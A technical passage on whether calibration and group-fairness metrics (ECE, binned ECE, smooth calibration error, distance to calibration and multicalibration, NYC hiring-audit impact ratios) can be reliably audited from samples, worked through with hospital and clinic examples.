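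The theorem applies only to strict guarantees. A label's variance is at most 1/4, so the bound is informative only when c + δ + 1/n is below about 0.046. It does not constrain a procedure that guarantees an ECE of at most 0.05, although the comparison of the two worlds above shows that an auditor could not verify that guarantee for an arbitrary model. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas had already proved an asymptotic version in 2020. As Rossellini and colleagues describe it, no recalibration method with an asymptotic guarantee on ECE can return a function that keeps all distinct predictions distinct.

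An auditor can avoid these results by assuming that the true frequency varies smoothly with the prediction, so that records with nearby predictions carry information about one another. T-Cal, a calibration test that Lee and colleagues published in 2023, relies on an assumption of this kind, and they also proved that continuity of the frequency curve alone is too weak. For any one distribution, averaging the labels of nearby predictions recovers the curve, and therefore ECE, as data accumulate, by a theorem that Charles Stone published in 1977. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequence of assuming only continuity as an error that remains "even with infinite data", which is too strong if taken literally. However, no single sample size is enough for every continuous curve. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026)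 states this uniform version of the obstacle and extends it to models that report a variance alongside each probability.

Ciosek and colleagues offer two ways to bound ECE from above. The first assumes a limit on the total amount by which the frequency curve rises and falls. This total is at most 1 if higher predictions always go with higher true frequencies. That condition is plausible for a trained classifier, but no finite sample can verify it. The second needs no assumption about the original model. It replaces each prediction with a random one nearby, at a typical distance h, which keeps the slope of the frequency curve at or below 1/(2h), or 50 for h = 0.01. In their experiments the noise hardly affected accuracy. In the two-point example, noise much larger than ε makes the two predictions practically indistinguishable, and ECE drops from nearly 1/2 to roughly the size of h. However,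 the auditor has then measured the noisy model, so the hospital would have to use that one.

### Binned ECE

Auditors usually divide the interval from 0 to 1 into bins and compare the average prediction with the average label in each bin. *Binned ECE* adds up these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the records. It is a weighted calibration error in which b must be constant on each bin, so it has the same Lipschitz constants as ECE, 1 in the ground truth and 2 in total variation.

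It is also easy to estimate. With B bins and m records, the expected error of the estimate is at most √(B/m), which is about 0.03 for 10 bins and 10,000 records. The number of different predictions doesn't matter, because every bin contains many records.

Binned ECE can jump when a prediction crosses a bin boundary. In the two-point example, the predictions are 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε. If the number of equal-width bins is odd, both predictions fall into the middle bin, their errors cancel, and binned ECE is 0. If the number is even, 1/2 is a boundary, the predictions fall into different bins, and binned ECE is 1/2 − ε. Using an odd number of bins doesn't prevent jumps at other boundaries. With three bins, a similar jump, of size 4/9, occurs at 1/3 when a third of the labels are 1. The hospital's model has a binned ECE of 0.25 with ten bins and 0.05 with three. Błasiok and colleagues cite two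 empirical studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

Binned ECE can underestimate or overestimate the true ECE. Errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin, which lowers the estimate. Sampling noise raises it, because every chance gap counts as positive. A perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 will score about 0.03 on 1,000 records in ten bins, though its true ECE is 0. *V-ECE* (2026) describes the estimator as biased and inconsistent, tending to overestimate.

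Błasiok and colleagues recommend two repairs for people who have to use bins: shifting all the boundaries together by a random amount, and adding the average bin width to the resulting error. The sum is never less than the distance to calibration, so a small value means the model is close to calibrated. However, the correction limits resolution, because with ten equal bins the score can't fall below 0.1.

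### Maximum calibration error

*Maximum calibration error* is the largest gap, rather than the average, over all the model's predictions. For the hospital's model it is 0.3, the gap for younger patients. People use it to measure the worst case, and a rare prediction counts as much as a common one.

The metric fails the requirement because of this equal weight. Suppose the model gives a prediction v to a share q of patients. The true frequency among them is an average over that share alone, so changing the ground truth by an ℓ1 distance of t can change the frequency by up to t/q. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/q, where q is the share of patients given the rarest prediction. It is finite for any one model with finitely many predictions, but no single constant works for every marginal.

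Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives one patient in 10,000 a prediction of 0.9. If the true rate among those patients drops from 0.9 to 0, the ground truth moves by 0.00009, but the maximum calibration error rises from 0 to 0.9. About 90% of samples of 1,000 patients include nobody from this group. The group can be even rarer, so by the two-point argument no finite sample size is enough to audit the maximum calibration error. Taking the maximum over bins doesn't help if a bin can be almost empty.

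Multiplying each gap by its share of patients reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1. Derhake and colleagues weight group errors by size for the same reason. But if the model spreads its predictions over thousands of values, each share is tiny and the weighted maximum is close to 0 even for a very poor model. Maximum calibration error is also discontinuous in the predictor, since it jumps from 0 to 1/2 − ε in the two-point example, as ECE does.

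### Smooth calibration error

ECE jumps in the two-point example because the function b can switch from −1 at 1/2 − ε to 1 at 1/2 + ε. *Smooth calibration error* (smCE) forbids the switch. It is the largest correlation between the prediction error and any bounded 1-Lipschitz function of the prediction,

smCE = max over w of E[w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))],

where w takes values between −1 and 1 and changes by no more than the prediction does. Between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, w can change by at most 2ε, which gives an smCE of ε/2 − ε². For ε = 0.01, smCE is 0.0049 and ECE is 0.49.

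Since smCE is a weighted calibration error, it is 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth and 2-Lipschitz in total variation. For the hospital's model, the weight function w that maximizes the error is −1 at 0.5 and −0.9 at 0.6, and smCE is 0.06. When the rate among older patients falls to 0.7, smCE rises by 0.045 to 0.105, which is within the bound of 0.05 on the change.

Gopalan and Hu prove that smCE is also 2-Lipschitz in the predictor. Changing f changes both the weight w(f(x)) and the error y − f(x), and each of these shifts smCE by at most the ℓ1 distance between the old and new predictors. The same reasoning, applied to individual prediction-label pairs, shows that smCE is 2-Lipschitz in earth mover's distance. The distribution of sampled pairs converges to the true distribution in that distance however many distinct predictions there are, so smCE can still be audited in cases where ECE cannot.

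Gopalan and Hu relate ECE and smCE to distances between two distributions. One is the distribution of real pairs of prediction and label, and the other keeps the predictions but draws each label with the predicted probability. ECE equals the total variation distance between them, while smCE lies between half their earth mover's distance and the whole of it. For a model with continuous outputs, 0.7 and 0.7001 are unrelated predictions under total variation but close together under earth mover's distance.

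### Distance to calibration

Distance to calibration (dCE) is not a weighted calibration error, so it needs its own proof. The proof uses Qiao's observation that the calibrated predictors are exactly those that split the inputs into groups S1, …, Sk and predict each group's true average. dCE is the smallest ℓ1 distance from f to any of these predictors.

Fix one partition and change the ground truth from p1 to p2, with the marginal unchanged. Write q_i for the probability of group S_i, and μ1(S_i) and μ2(S_i) for its average label under the two ground truths. Each prediction in the group is now compared with μ2(S_i) instead of μ1(S_i), so the cost changes by at most

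Σᵢ q_i · |μ1(S_i) − μ2(S_i)| ≤ ℓ1(p1, p2).

The inequality holds because the average of a group can't move by more than the average movement of its members.

Now let P be the cheapest partition under p2. Under p1 its cost is at most dCE(f, p2) + ℓ1(p1, p2). The cheapest partition under p1 costs no more than P does, so

dCE(f, p1) ≤ dCE(f, p2) + ℓ1(p1, p2).

Exchanging p1 and p2 gives the reverse bound, so dCE is 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth. The proof depends on the list of partitions being the same under both ground truths. A change in p* moves the calibrated predictors a little, but each partition still defines one.

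Qiao's constant of 5 in total variation comes from the same description. If the marginal changes too, the cost of a partition changes for two reasons. The inputs have new weights, which contributes at most TV, and the groups have new averages, for which Qiao allows 4 · TV. However, 2 · TV is enough for the averages. If the probability of label 1 in a group changes by r and that of label 0 by s, the new average adds at most |r| + |s| to the cost, and these amounts sum to at most 2 · TV over all groups. The constant can therefore be 3, which would cut the plug-in sample sizes based on 5 by almost two thirds.

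Błasiok and colleagues prove that any metric that gives calibrated predictors an error of 0 and is L-Lipschitz in the predictor is at most L times dCE. ECE breaks this limit for every L, since in the two-point example dCE is only ε and the ratio of ECE to dCE grows without bound as ε shrinks. This ratio can become very large only when a model makes different predictions that are very close together. Rossellini and colleagues show that if different predictions are always at least β apart, ECE is at most (1 + 1/β) times dCE. For a model that rounds to the nearest 10%, ECE is therefore at most 11 times dCE.

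The table gives the constants for all five metrics. The last column is for an unlimited number of different inputs. Qiao proves that the sample dCE needs must grow with the number of inputs, so dCE fails in this case, as does ECE.

| Metric | Constant in p*, marginal fixed | Constant in total variation | Continuous in the predictor | Auditable with unlimited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 1 | 2 | No | No |
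| Binned ECE, fixed bins | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Maximum calibration error | 1 / share of the rarest prediction | None | No | No |
| smCE | 1 | 2 | Yes, constant 2 | Yes |
| dCE | 1 | 5 (Qiao), reducible to 3 | Yes, constant 1 | No |

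## Do group fairness measures meet the requirement?

Most group fairness measures do not meet the requirement, for the same reason that maximum calibration error does not. They compare how a model treats different groups of people, usually through averages within each group or within the members of a group who share an outcome. Each average is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of the group or outcome. A slight change in the ground truth can change the fraction more when the denominator is smaller.

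### Rates and ratios

Suppose the hospital offers a follow-up visit to every patient whose prediction is above a cutoff. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members whom the model selects. The gap between two groups' selection rates does not depend on the ground truth, since the model selects patients from their inputs alone. With the marginal fixed, the gap's Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, and the auditor doesn't need labels to measure it.

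The gap does depend on the marginal. If a group makes up a share q of the population, a change of t in total variation can move its selection rate by up to t/q. For a group of one patient in 10,000, the rate can go from 0 to 1/2 while the distribution moves by 0.00005. Groups can be even rarer, so by the two-point argument no fixed sample size is enough to audit the gap, even though its Lipschitz constant in the ground truth is 0. The gap is also discontinuous in the predictor, because nudging a whole group's predictions across the cutoff moves its selection rate from 0 to 1.

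The *true positive rate* is the share of patients with label 1 whom the model selects, which here means the share of returning patients who get a visit. It depends on the ground truth because it conditions on the label. Let π be the probability that a random patient belongs to the group and returns. If the ground truth moves by an ℓ1 distance of s, the group's true positive rate can change by up to s/π.

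If a group is 1% of the population and has a return rate of 30%, π is 0.003. The model selects half the group, and the return rate is 30% in both halves, so the true positive rate is 0.50. If the return rate were instead 40% among the selected patients and 20% among the others, the group's overall rate would still be 30%, and the ground truth would have moved by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The probability that a patient is in the group, is selected and returns would then be 0.002, so the true positive rate would be 0.002/0.003, or 0.67. That change is 167 times as large as the change in the ground truth. If the selected half stayed at 30% and the unselected half fell to 10%, the ground truth would move by the same 0.001, and the true positive rate would be 0.75.

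A sample of 1,000 records contains, on average, three returning patients from this group. As before, 738 of them are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, but collecting that many takes about 246,000 records.

The problem remains for larger groups, because returning patients can be rare in a group of any size. The true positive rate is 1 if the model selects every patient who returns and 0 if it selects none of them. Both cases can occur with ground truths arbitrarily close to one in which nobody returns, so the gap in true positive rates has no Lipschitz constant, even between two halves of the population. The false positive rate, which conditions on label 0, fails in the same way when almost everybody returns.

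Employment auditors often use a ratio instead of a gap, dividing a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The ratio does not depend on the ground truth either, but it involves a second division. If the group makes up a share q of the population and the highest rate is r, moving a mass t of the group's members from unselected to selected changes the ratio by t/(qr). When the group is 1% of the population and the highest selection rate is 2%, the ratio changes by 5,000t.

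### The worst group's score

A common group measure of calibration computes the calibration error within each group on a list, where groups may overlap, and reports the largest error. Like maximum calibration error, this *unweighted worst-group error* has a Lipschitz constant of 1/q, where q is now the share of the smallest group.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring multi-calibration* how much this matters on real data. They trained a model on a survey of 134,094 Californian households to predict which ones had a tablet computer, and kept a quarter of the households for testing. They then generated up to 1,000 subgroups of at least ten households by splitting at random on variables such as county and number of vehicles. For each subgroup they computed the *Kuiper statistic*, which is the largest absolute sum of prediction errors over any interval of predictions, divided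 by the subgroup's size. With the marginal fixed, this statistic is 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth, but like ECE it jumps when the predictor changes slightly, from 0 to almost 1/4 in the two-point example.

Recalibrating the model lowered the statistic for the whole population from 0.057 to 0.004, but the unweighted maximum over subgroups rose from 0.41 to 0.53. In the two subgroups with these maximum scores, a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.20 and 0.19 by chance. Such high chance scores imply that the subgroups had effective sizes of at most about 15 and 18 households, in a test set of about 33,500.

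Guy and colleagues found much the same in 72 combinations of model, recalibration method and dataset, and call the unweighted maximum "completely useless", which may be too strong. The score of 0.53 is about 4.6 times the standard deviation expected from chance. That is large even for the worst of 1,000 subgroups, so some of the miscalibration is probably real, though 18 households are too few to estimate its size.

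Groups chosen by hand are usually bigger. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) used nine datasets with roughly 10 to 20 groups each and left out any group below 0.5% of the data. It measured calibration with binned ECE and with a smoothed version that averages over nearby predictions. On a medical survey of 11,079 records, an ordinary neural network had a smoothed ECE of 0.024 overall and 0.086 in its worst group. On census data with 195,665 records, the figures were 0.012 and 0.058. Derhake and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 study, say that small groups often determined the worst score.

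Chance could account for a good part of these scores. The smallest group in the medical survey has 704 members, so the test set, a fifth of the data, should include about 141 of them. On 141 records, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread predictions would have a ten-bin ECE of about 0.08. This ECE would be lower if the predictions cluster near 0, as they probably do in a group where only 14% of labels are 1. The neural network's worst-group binned ECE was 0.106.

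Hansen and colleagues also found that the two versions of ECE disagree most in small groups. On the medical survey, one algorithm for improving calibration within groups cut a decision tree's worst-group binned ECE from 0.261 to 0.156. The worst-group smoothed ECE fell only from 0.166 to 0.155, which is within the variation between runs.

### Weighting by size

The usual fix, as with maximum calibration error, is to multiply each group's error by the probability in its denominator. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Michael Kearns and colleagues multiply the difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. For false positive rates, they use the probability that a person belongs to the group and has label 0. The group's share alone would not be enough, since label 0 can be rare within the group.

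The same method works for true positive rates. Suppose the hospital wants a true positive rate of 0.80 in every group. In the example above, the small group's shortfall drops from 0.30 to 0.13 when the ground truth moves by 0.001. Multiplied by 0.003, the shortfall drops from 0.0009 to 0.0004. This drop of 0.0005 is half the change in the ground truth.

For calibration, Derhake and colleagues define the *worst-group distance* (wdMC) as

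wdMC(f, p*) = max over groups S of P(S) · dCE(f, p* within S),

where P(S) is the group's share of the population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a similar maximum with ECE in place of dCE. For the hospital's model, younger patients set the maximum, and wdMC is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The worst-group distance is 1-Lipschitz in the ground truth. Within a group S, dCE changes by at most the average change in p* among the group's members. Multiplying that average by P(S) gives the part of the total ℓ1 change that falls inside S, which is at most the total, so the maximum over groups also changes by at most the total. Changes in the marginal cause no jumps, because the partition argument that gave dCE a constant of 3 in total variation also works inside a group. The worst-group distance has other faults, including local minima that are not global.

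### What the weights hide

A small group's weighted error is low even when the model is wrong about everyone in it. Suppose a group is 1% of the population, everyone in it has label 1, and the model predicts 0 for all of them. The group's error is 1, the maximum, but its weighted error is 0.01. A group with half the population has the same weighted error when its unweighted error is 0.02. A regulator who accepts a weighted error of 0.02 in effect exempts every group below 2% of the population. Hansen and colleagues report an unweighted maximum partly because they see a fairness problem in averages that depend on group size.

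The objection is right that a bad prediction hurts a patient just as much in a small group as in a large one. But an unweighted score doesn't protect anyone if it mostly reflects chance, so an auditor has to decide how much less weight to give small groups.

Guy and colleagues discount small groups less. They divide each subgroup's Kuiper statistic by the standard deviation expected from chance, then scale the result so that the whole population has a weight of 1. If predictions are spread similarly in each group, this amounts to weighting by √q instead of q. They credit the idea to 2023 theoretical work by Haghtalab and colleagues. The table compares the weights for a group that is 1% of the population, in a sample of 10,000. Chance variation is the weight times the standard deviation of the group's average error when its labels are fair coin tosses.

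| Weight on the group's error | Lipschitz constant in p* | Chance variation | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 1 |
| √q | 10 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| q | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

For the whole population, chance variation is 0.005 under every weighting. Weighting by √q therefore gives each group the same chance variation as the population, while weighting by q reduces the weight of small groups more than sampling error requires.

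However, the √q weighting is not Lipschitz in the ground truth, because its constant, 1/√q, grows without limit as groups get smaller. The weighted score is still continuous. A group's weighted score is at most √q, so when the ground truth moves by t, the score moves by at most the smaller of √q and t/√q, which is never more than √t. This is a Hölder condition with exponent 1/2, like the one for root mean squared error. A strict reading of the Lipschitz requirement would therefore rule out a metric that gives small groups more weight and that an auditor can estimate from an ordinary sample.

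Small groups can still have no effect on the score. In the Californian data, the maximum with these weights was 0.057 before recalibration and 0.017 afterwards. The statistic for the whole population before recalibration was also 0.057, so no subgroup affected the score until overall calibration improved. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that their weights tend to reduce the influence of small, badly calibrated subgroups.

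Another option is to set a minimum group size and leave the remaining groups unweighted. Hansen and colleagues chose a minimum of 0.5%, which limits the Lipschitz constant to 200. They describe it as a compromise, since the number of samples needed to calibrate a model on every group grows in proportion to one over the smallest group's share, but if all the groups are large, the result may be little better than ordinary calibration. A minimum also makes the score jump when a group's share crosses it, and it does not help with true positive rates when positives are rare.

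An auditor can avoid weights by reporting every group's error with a confidence interval. The intervals have to hold for all groups at once, because among many groups some will look bad by chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, reject a single margin of error for every group because the estimates for small groups are too erratic. Instead, they multiply each group's estimation error by a weight, roughly the square of the group's share, and find the likely size of the largest product by resampling the data. They then divide by each group's weight to get an interval for its unweighted error.

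In its simplest form, this method gives useless intervals for all but the largest groups. Cherian and Candès rescale it so that, for groups above a chosen minimum share, the margin shrinks as the number of people in the group grows, as in an ordinary confidence interval. With a minimum of 1%, a group of 0.1% gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group of 1%. Such an interval will often include every possible value, which at least shows that the auditor doesn't know the group's error.

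They also developed a method for flagging groups and tried it on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using data on 6,781 people, they checked 58 groups defined by combinations of race, gender and age for false positive rates more than five percentage points above average. In large samples, the method keeps the expected share of mistaken flags to 10%.

### New York City's rule for hiring tools

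New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category to get its *impact ratio*. The auditor does this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The rule sets no passing mark, but federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

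The notice includes an example with 2,571 applicants in fourteen combined categories. Only the smallest category, Native American or Alaska Native women, has an impact ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.68. The ratio is an exact record of what happened to these 17 women, but it is very weak evidence of how the tool treats such applicants in general. A 95% confidence interval for their selection rate runs from 18% to 67%, which corresponds to impact ratios from 0.35 to above 1.

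*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, says the auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it represents less than 2% of the data. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes this as consistent with the federal guidelines. In the example, 2% is about 51 people, so the auditor could leave out the three of the fourteen categories that have 17, 24 and 32 applicants. The lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806, for Black men, which is above four fifths.

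The exclusion is optional, and if it is used, the published summary must still justify it and give the category's selection rate and number of applicants, so anyone can calculate the missing ratio and see how few people it describes. A single score weighted by group size would hide both the ratio and the number of people.

Sampling error depends on the number of people, though, so a minimum share is a poor guide to it. The rule's second example covers a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit" and compares the share of each category that scores above the median. Two percent of the applicants is about three people, so a category of four has to be included. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, and their rate of 75% ties for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio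 for white women would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.40.

With a million applicants, an auditor could exclude a category of 19,000 people, even though that is enough to estimate its selection rate to within one percentage point. The rule lets employers use test data when they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but it doesn't define that term. Requiring a minimum number of applicants, or a confidence interval beside each ratio, would address sampling error more directly.

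## Why does the distance to multicalibration jump?

Maximum calibration error and the gap in true positive rates can change sharply because they divide by the probability of something rare. Weighting by that probability repairs both metrics. It doesn't repair the distance to multicalibration, which jumps for a different reason and can do so with only two groups, even if each contains two thirds of the population.

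### One predictor for every group

A predictor is *multicalibrated* on a collection of groups if it is perfectly calibrated within each one, meaning that among the members of a group who get the prediction v, a fraction v have label 1. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) introduced this condition as a fairness requirement and allowed the groups to overlap. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim et al., 2022) describes the harm that multicalibration guards against as stereotyping, where a model gives everyone in a group much the same prediction despite real differences between them. If half of all older patients return to hospital, a model can predict 0.5 for every older patient and be calibrated among them. But if 80% of older diabetics return, the model is not calibrated on them, and adding them as a group reveals the error.

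The ground truth is multicalibrated on any collection of groups, and other predictors may be too. Derhake and colleagues define the *distance to multicalibration* (dMC) as the ℓ1 distance from f to the nearest of them:

dMC(f, p*) = min of ℓ1(f, g) over all predictors g that are multicalibrated under p*.

The worst-group distance is more lenient than dMC because the nearest calibrated predictor can differ from group to group, whereas dMC requires a single predictor that is calibrated in all the groups at once.

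The difference can be very large. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) had already defined both distances for a forecaster who makes one prediction a day, and called the second one "strong". It considers the case where every day is its own group, so a forecast is calibrated only if it equals that day's outcome, 0 or 1. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, any forecast misses by 0.5 on average, so over 1,000 days the strong distance, which adds up the daily errors, is about 500. The worst-group version is the largest error on any one day, which is at most 1.

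Distance to multicalibration is continuous in the predictor. If the true distribution is fixed, so is the set of multicalibrated predictors, and a predictor's distance to a fixed set can't change by more than the predictor moves. Any jump must therefore come from a change in the set, which depends on the ground truth.

### Two clinics

Derhake and colleagues use three equally likely inputs to prove that dMC jumps. To make their example concrete, suppose a hospital has two follow-up clinics, A and B, and some patients attend both. The model predicts 0.5 for everybody.

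| Patients | Share of all patients | Model's prediction | True probability of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A only | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both clinics | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Clinic B only | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.8 + α |

The two groups are the patients of clinic A (the first two rows) and the patients of clinic B (the last two). The number α lies between 0 and 0.2 and measures how much worse clinic B's patients do than clinic A's.

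Each group contains two kinds of patient, so a calibrated predictor can either separate them or combine them. On clinic A's patients, the calibrated predictors are therefore

- 0.8 for patients of A only and 0.2 for patients of both clinics, or
- 0.5 for all of them.

On clinic B's patients, they are

- 0.2 for patients of both clinics and 0.8 + α for patients of B only, or
- 0.5 + α/2 for all of them.

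A multicalibrated predictor must appear on both lists and give patients who belong to both clinics a single prediction. That prediction is 0.2 or 0.5 on the first list, and 0.2 or 0.5 + α/2 on the second. Both lists always include 0.2, and choosing it gives the ground truth. The only other possible match is between 0.5 and 0.5 + α/2, which requires α = 0.

If α is above 0, the ground truth is thus the only multicalibrated predictor, and

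dMC = (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + α)/3 = 0.3 + α/3.

If α is 0, the model is multicalibrated, so dMC is 0. The total variation distance between the two worlds is α/3, because they differ only in the labels of one third of the patients.

| α | Total variation distance from α = 0 | Worst-group distance | dMC | Records needed to detect α, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.3033 | 16,000 |
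| 0.001 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 | 0.30033 | 1.6 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.000033 | 0.000033 | 0.300033 | 160 million |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column uses the same bound as for the coins, which requires a total KL divergence of at least 1.66 for 5% error. When α is 0.001, a record contributes about 0.000001, since two thirds of the records carry no information about α. The best test needs about 5 million records by the normal approximation, which is more than the bound requires.

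The two values of dMC are always more than 0.3 apart, so by the two-point argument no fixed sample size is enough to measure dMC even to within 0.15. The worst-group distance, however, changes by exactly as much as the distribution does.

### Why overlap causes the jump

Distance to calibration has no such jumps because, with a single group, every way of dividing the inputs gives a calibrated predictor, whatever the ground truth is. The same is true for groups that don't overlap, since we can calibrate the predictor in each group without affecting the others.

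When groups overlap, there may be no multicalibrated predictor for a given way of dividing the inputs. For example, a predictor that gives all three kinds of patient the same prediction is multicalibrated only if that prediction equals both the average for clinic A's patients, 0.5, and the average for clinic B's patients, 0.5 + α/2. This is possible when the averages are equal. If they differ by any amount, no single prediction can equal both, so adjusting the prediction slightly doesn't make the predictor multicalibrated.

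At α = 0.001, the model's prediction for clinic B's patients is off by only 0.0005 on average. The model is very nearly multicalibrated, in the sense that its error in each group is tiny. But dMC measures the distance to the nearest exactly multicalibrated predictor. Here that is the ground truth, which differs from the model's prediction by at least 0.3 for every patient.

Derhake and colleagues observe that a discontinuity can only lower dMC, because a tie adds multicalibrated predictors to the set without removing any. If a sequence of ground truths converges to p*, and each has a multicalibrated predictor, then any limit of those predictors is multicalibrated under p*. An auditor near a tie therefore risks rejecting a model that is exactly multicalibrated, or passing one that is 0.3 away from the nearest multicalibrated predictor.

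### Richer groups and weaker conditions

In the clinic example, when α is 0, the model predicts 0.5 for everybody and is multicalibrated, yet 60% of all patients return. This happens because patients of both clinics, who have the lowest risk, count in both groups' averages but only once in the overall average. Multicalibration therefore does not imply calibration on the whole population, even when the groups together cover it.

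One might hope to prevent the jump by adding the whole population as a third group. In this example it works, because the model is then never multicalibrated and dMC stays near 0.3. But a fourth kind of patient brings the jump back. Suppose the hospital also has patients who attend neither clinic and return with probability 0.2, and that each kind is now a quarter of the population. We can use five groups:

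- patients of clinic A
- patients of clinic B
- patients who don't attend A
- patients who don't attend B
- everybody

At α = 0, the average in every group is 0.5, so the model is multicalibrated. For any α above 0, the same argument as before shows that the ground truth is the only multicalibrated predictor, so dMC is 0.3 + α/4.

Derhake and colleagues prove that the jump can occur in domains of any size. They construct a collection that includes the whole population and the complement of every group, with each group making up a constant fraction of the population. An arbitrarily small change in the ground truth moves dMC from 0 to at least 0.2. The jump therefore doesn't depend on having a tiny domain, rare groups or an incomplete list of groups.

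Weakening the condition does not necessarily help either, but weakening it to *multiaccuracy* removes the jump in the original example. Multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction in each group equal the average label. Predicting 0.5 for the first two kinds of patient and 0.5 + α for the third gives the right average in both clinics, and this predictor is only α/3 away from the model. In general, if g has the right group averages under one ground truth, we can add the change in p* to g and get the right averages under the new one, provided the predictions stay between 0 and 1.

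Multiaccuracy is a weak guarantee, though, and researchers have proposed two conditions that are stronger than it but weaker than full multicalibration. Derhake and colleagues report that the distance to either condition can jump.

*Low-degree multicalibration*, which Gopalan, Kim and colleagues proposed because it takes fewer samples to achieve, requires the prediction errors in each group to average zero, even after we multiply them by powers of the prediction. For degree k, the condition is

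E[1(x in S) · f(x)ʲ · (y − f(x))] = 0 for every group S and every j from 0 to k − 1.

Degree 1 is multiaccuracy, and the two-clinic example already shows a jump at degree 2. Take a group of two equally likely inputs with predictions g1 and g2. The first condition (j = 0) makes their expected errors e and −e. The second (j = 1) then requires e · (g1 − g2) = 0, so either both errors are zero or the predictions are equal. These are exactly the calibrated predictors listed above, so the degree-2 distance jumps from 0 to above 0.3, just as dMC does. The jump remains at higher degrees because these predictors also meet the added conditions.

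Gopalan, Kim and colleagues describe the degree-2 condition as one that an auditor can check from labels and predictions alone. This is compatible with the jump because they measure the size of the largest violation, while the jump is in the distance to a predictor with no violations. The size of the largest violation is an average over records, which is easy to estimate, and in the example it is α/3.

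*Calibrated multiaccuracy* combines multiaccuracy with calibration on the whole population. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025), by Sílvia Casacuberta and colleagues, shows that this combination is enough for several results that previously needed full multicalibration. The distance to calibrated multiaccuracy also jumps in the four-kind hospital, even with only the two clinics as groups. At α = 0, the model has the right average in each clinic and is calibrated overall, so its distance is 0. For α above 0, a multiaccurate predictor must assign patients who are only in B a value exactly α higher than patients who are only in A, so it can't give everybody the same value. Checking the other ways of dividing the four kinds shows that the only multiaccurate predictor that is also calibrated overall is the ground truth, which is at a distance of 0.3 + α/4 from the model.

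### Do exact ties matter?

One objection is that exact ties never happen. In the two-clinic example, the averages tie only if patients who visit only A and patients who visit only B have the same probability of return. The possible ground truths for the three kinds of patient form a cube, and the ties form a plane inside it, which has no volume.

Derhake and colleagues prove this in general. Outside a set of ground truths with measure zero, dMC equals the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated on every group and every intersection of groups. This is because a finite set of inputs can be divided in only finitely many ways, and each additional multicalibrated predictor requires at least one exact equation between averages. In the two-clinic example, the intersection is the patients of both clinics. Calibration on them requires the prediction 0.2, so the ground truth is the only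 predictor left.

This gives the objection some force. If the true probabilities came from a continuous random draw, an auditor could ignore ties, report the distance for the intersections, and be right with probability 1. The auditor would be right even near a tie, where dMC and the reported distance are both just above 0.3.

But the argument holds only if exact ties never occur in practice, and the continuous draw that would rule them out is only an assumption. If ties are unlikely but possible, an auditor who wants a guarantee for every ground truth has to distinguish exact ties from near ones, which can take arbitrarily many records. An auditor who always reports the distance for the intersections is in effect using a different metric, the continuized distance, whose value can be very different at a tie.

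The jump is also sharper because ties are rare. Suppose we replace each kind of patient in the four-kind hospital at α = 0 with a thousand patients who have the same probability of return. The model is still multicalibrated on all five groups. But almost every small change to the four thousand probabilities destroys the relevant ties and raises dMC to about 0.3. Nearly all ground truths close to this one therefore have a large distance, so an auditor with a very accurate estimate of p* still cannot tell whether the distance is 0 or about 0.3.

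Exact ties can also arise when a feature has no effect on the outcome, because two inputs that differ only in that feature have the same true probability. For example, α is 0 if the two clinics are equally good and their patients are otherwise alike. A continuous draw would rule out such ties, but "no effect" is the standard null hypothesis in statistics and is sometimes true.

Ties also arise when the labels are certain. Suppose every patient who attends only one clinic returns and no patient who attends both does, so that p* is (1, 0, 1). Half of each clinic's patients return, so predicting 0.5 for everybody is again exactly multicalibrated, though it is off by 0.5 for every patient. If the last probability is instead 1 − α for a small α > 0, the ground truth is the only multicalibrated predictor, and the dMC of predicting 0.5 for everybody jumps from 0 to 0.5 − α/3.

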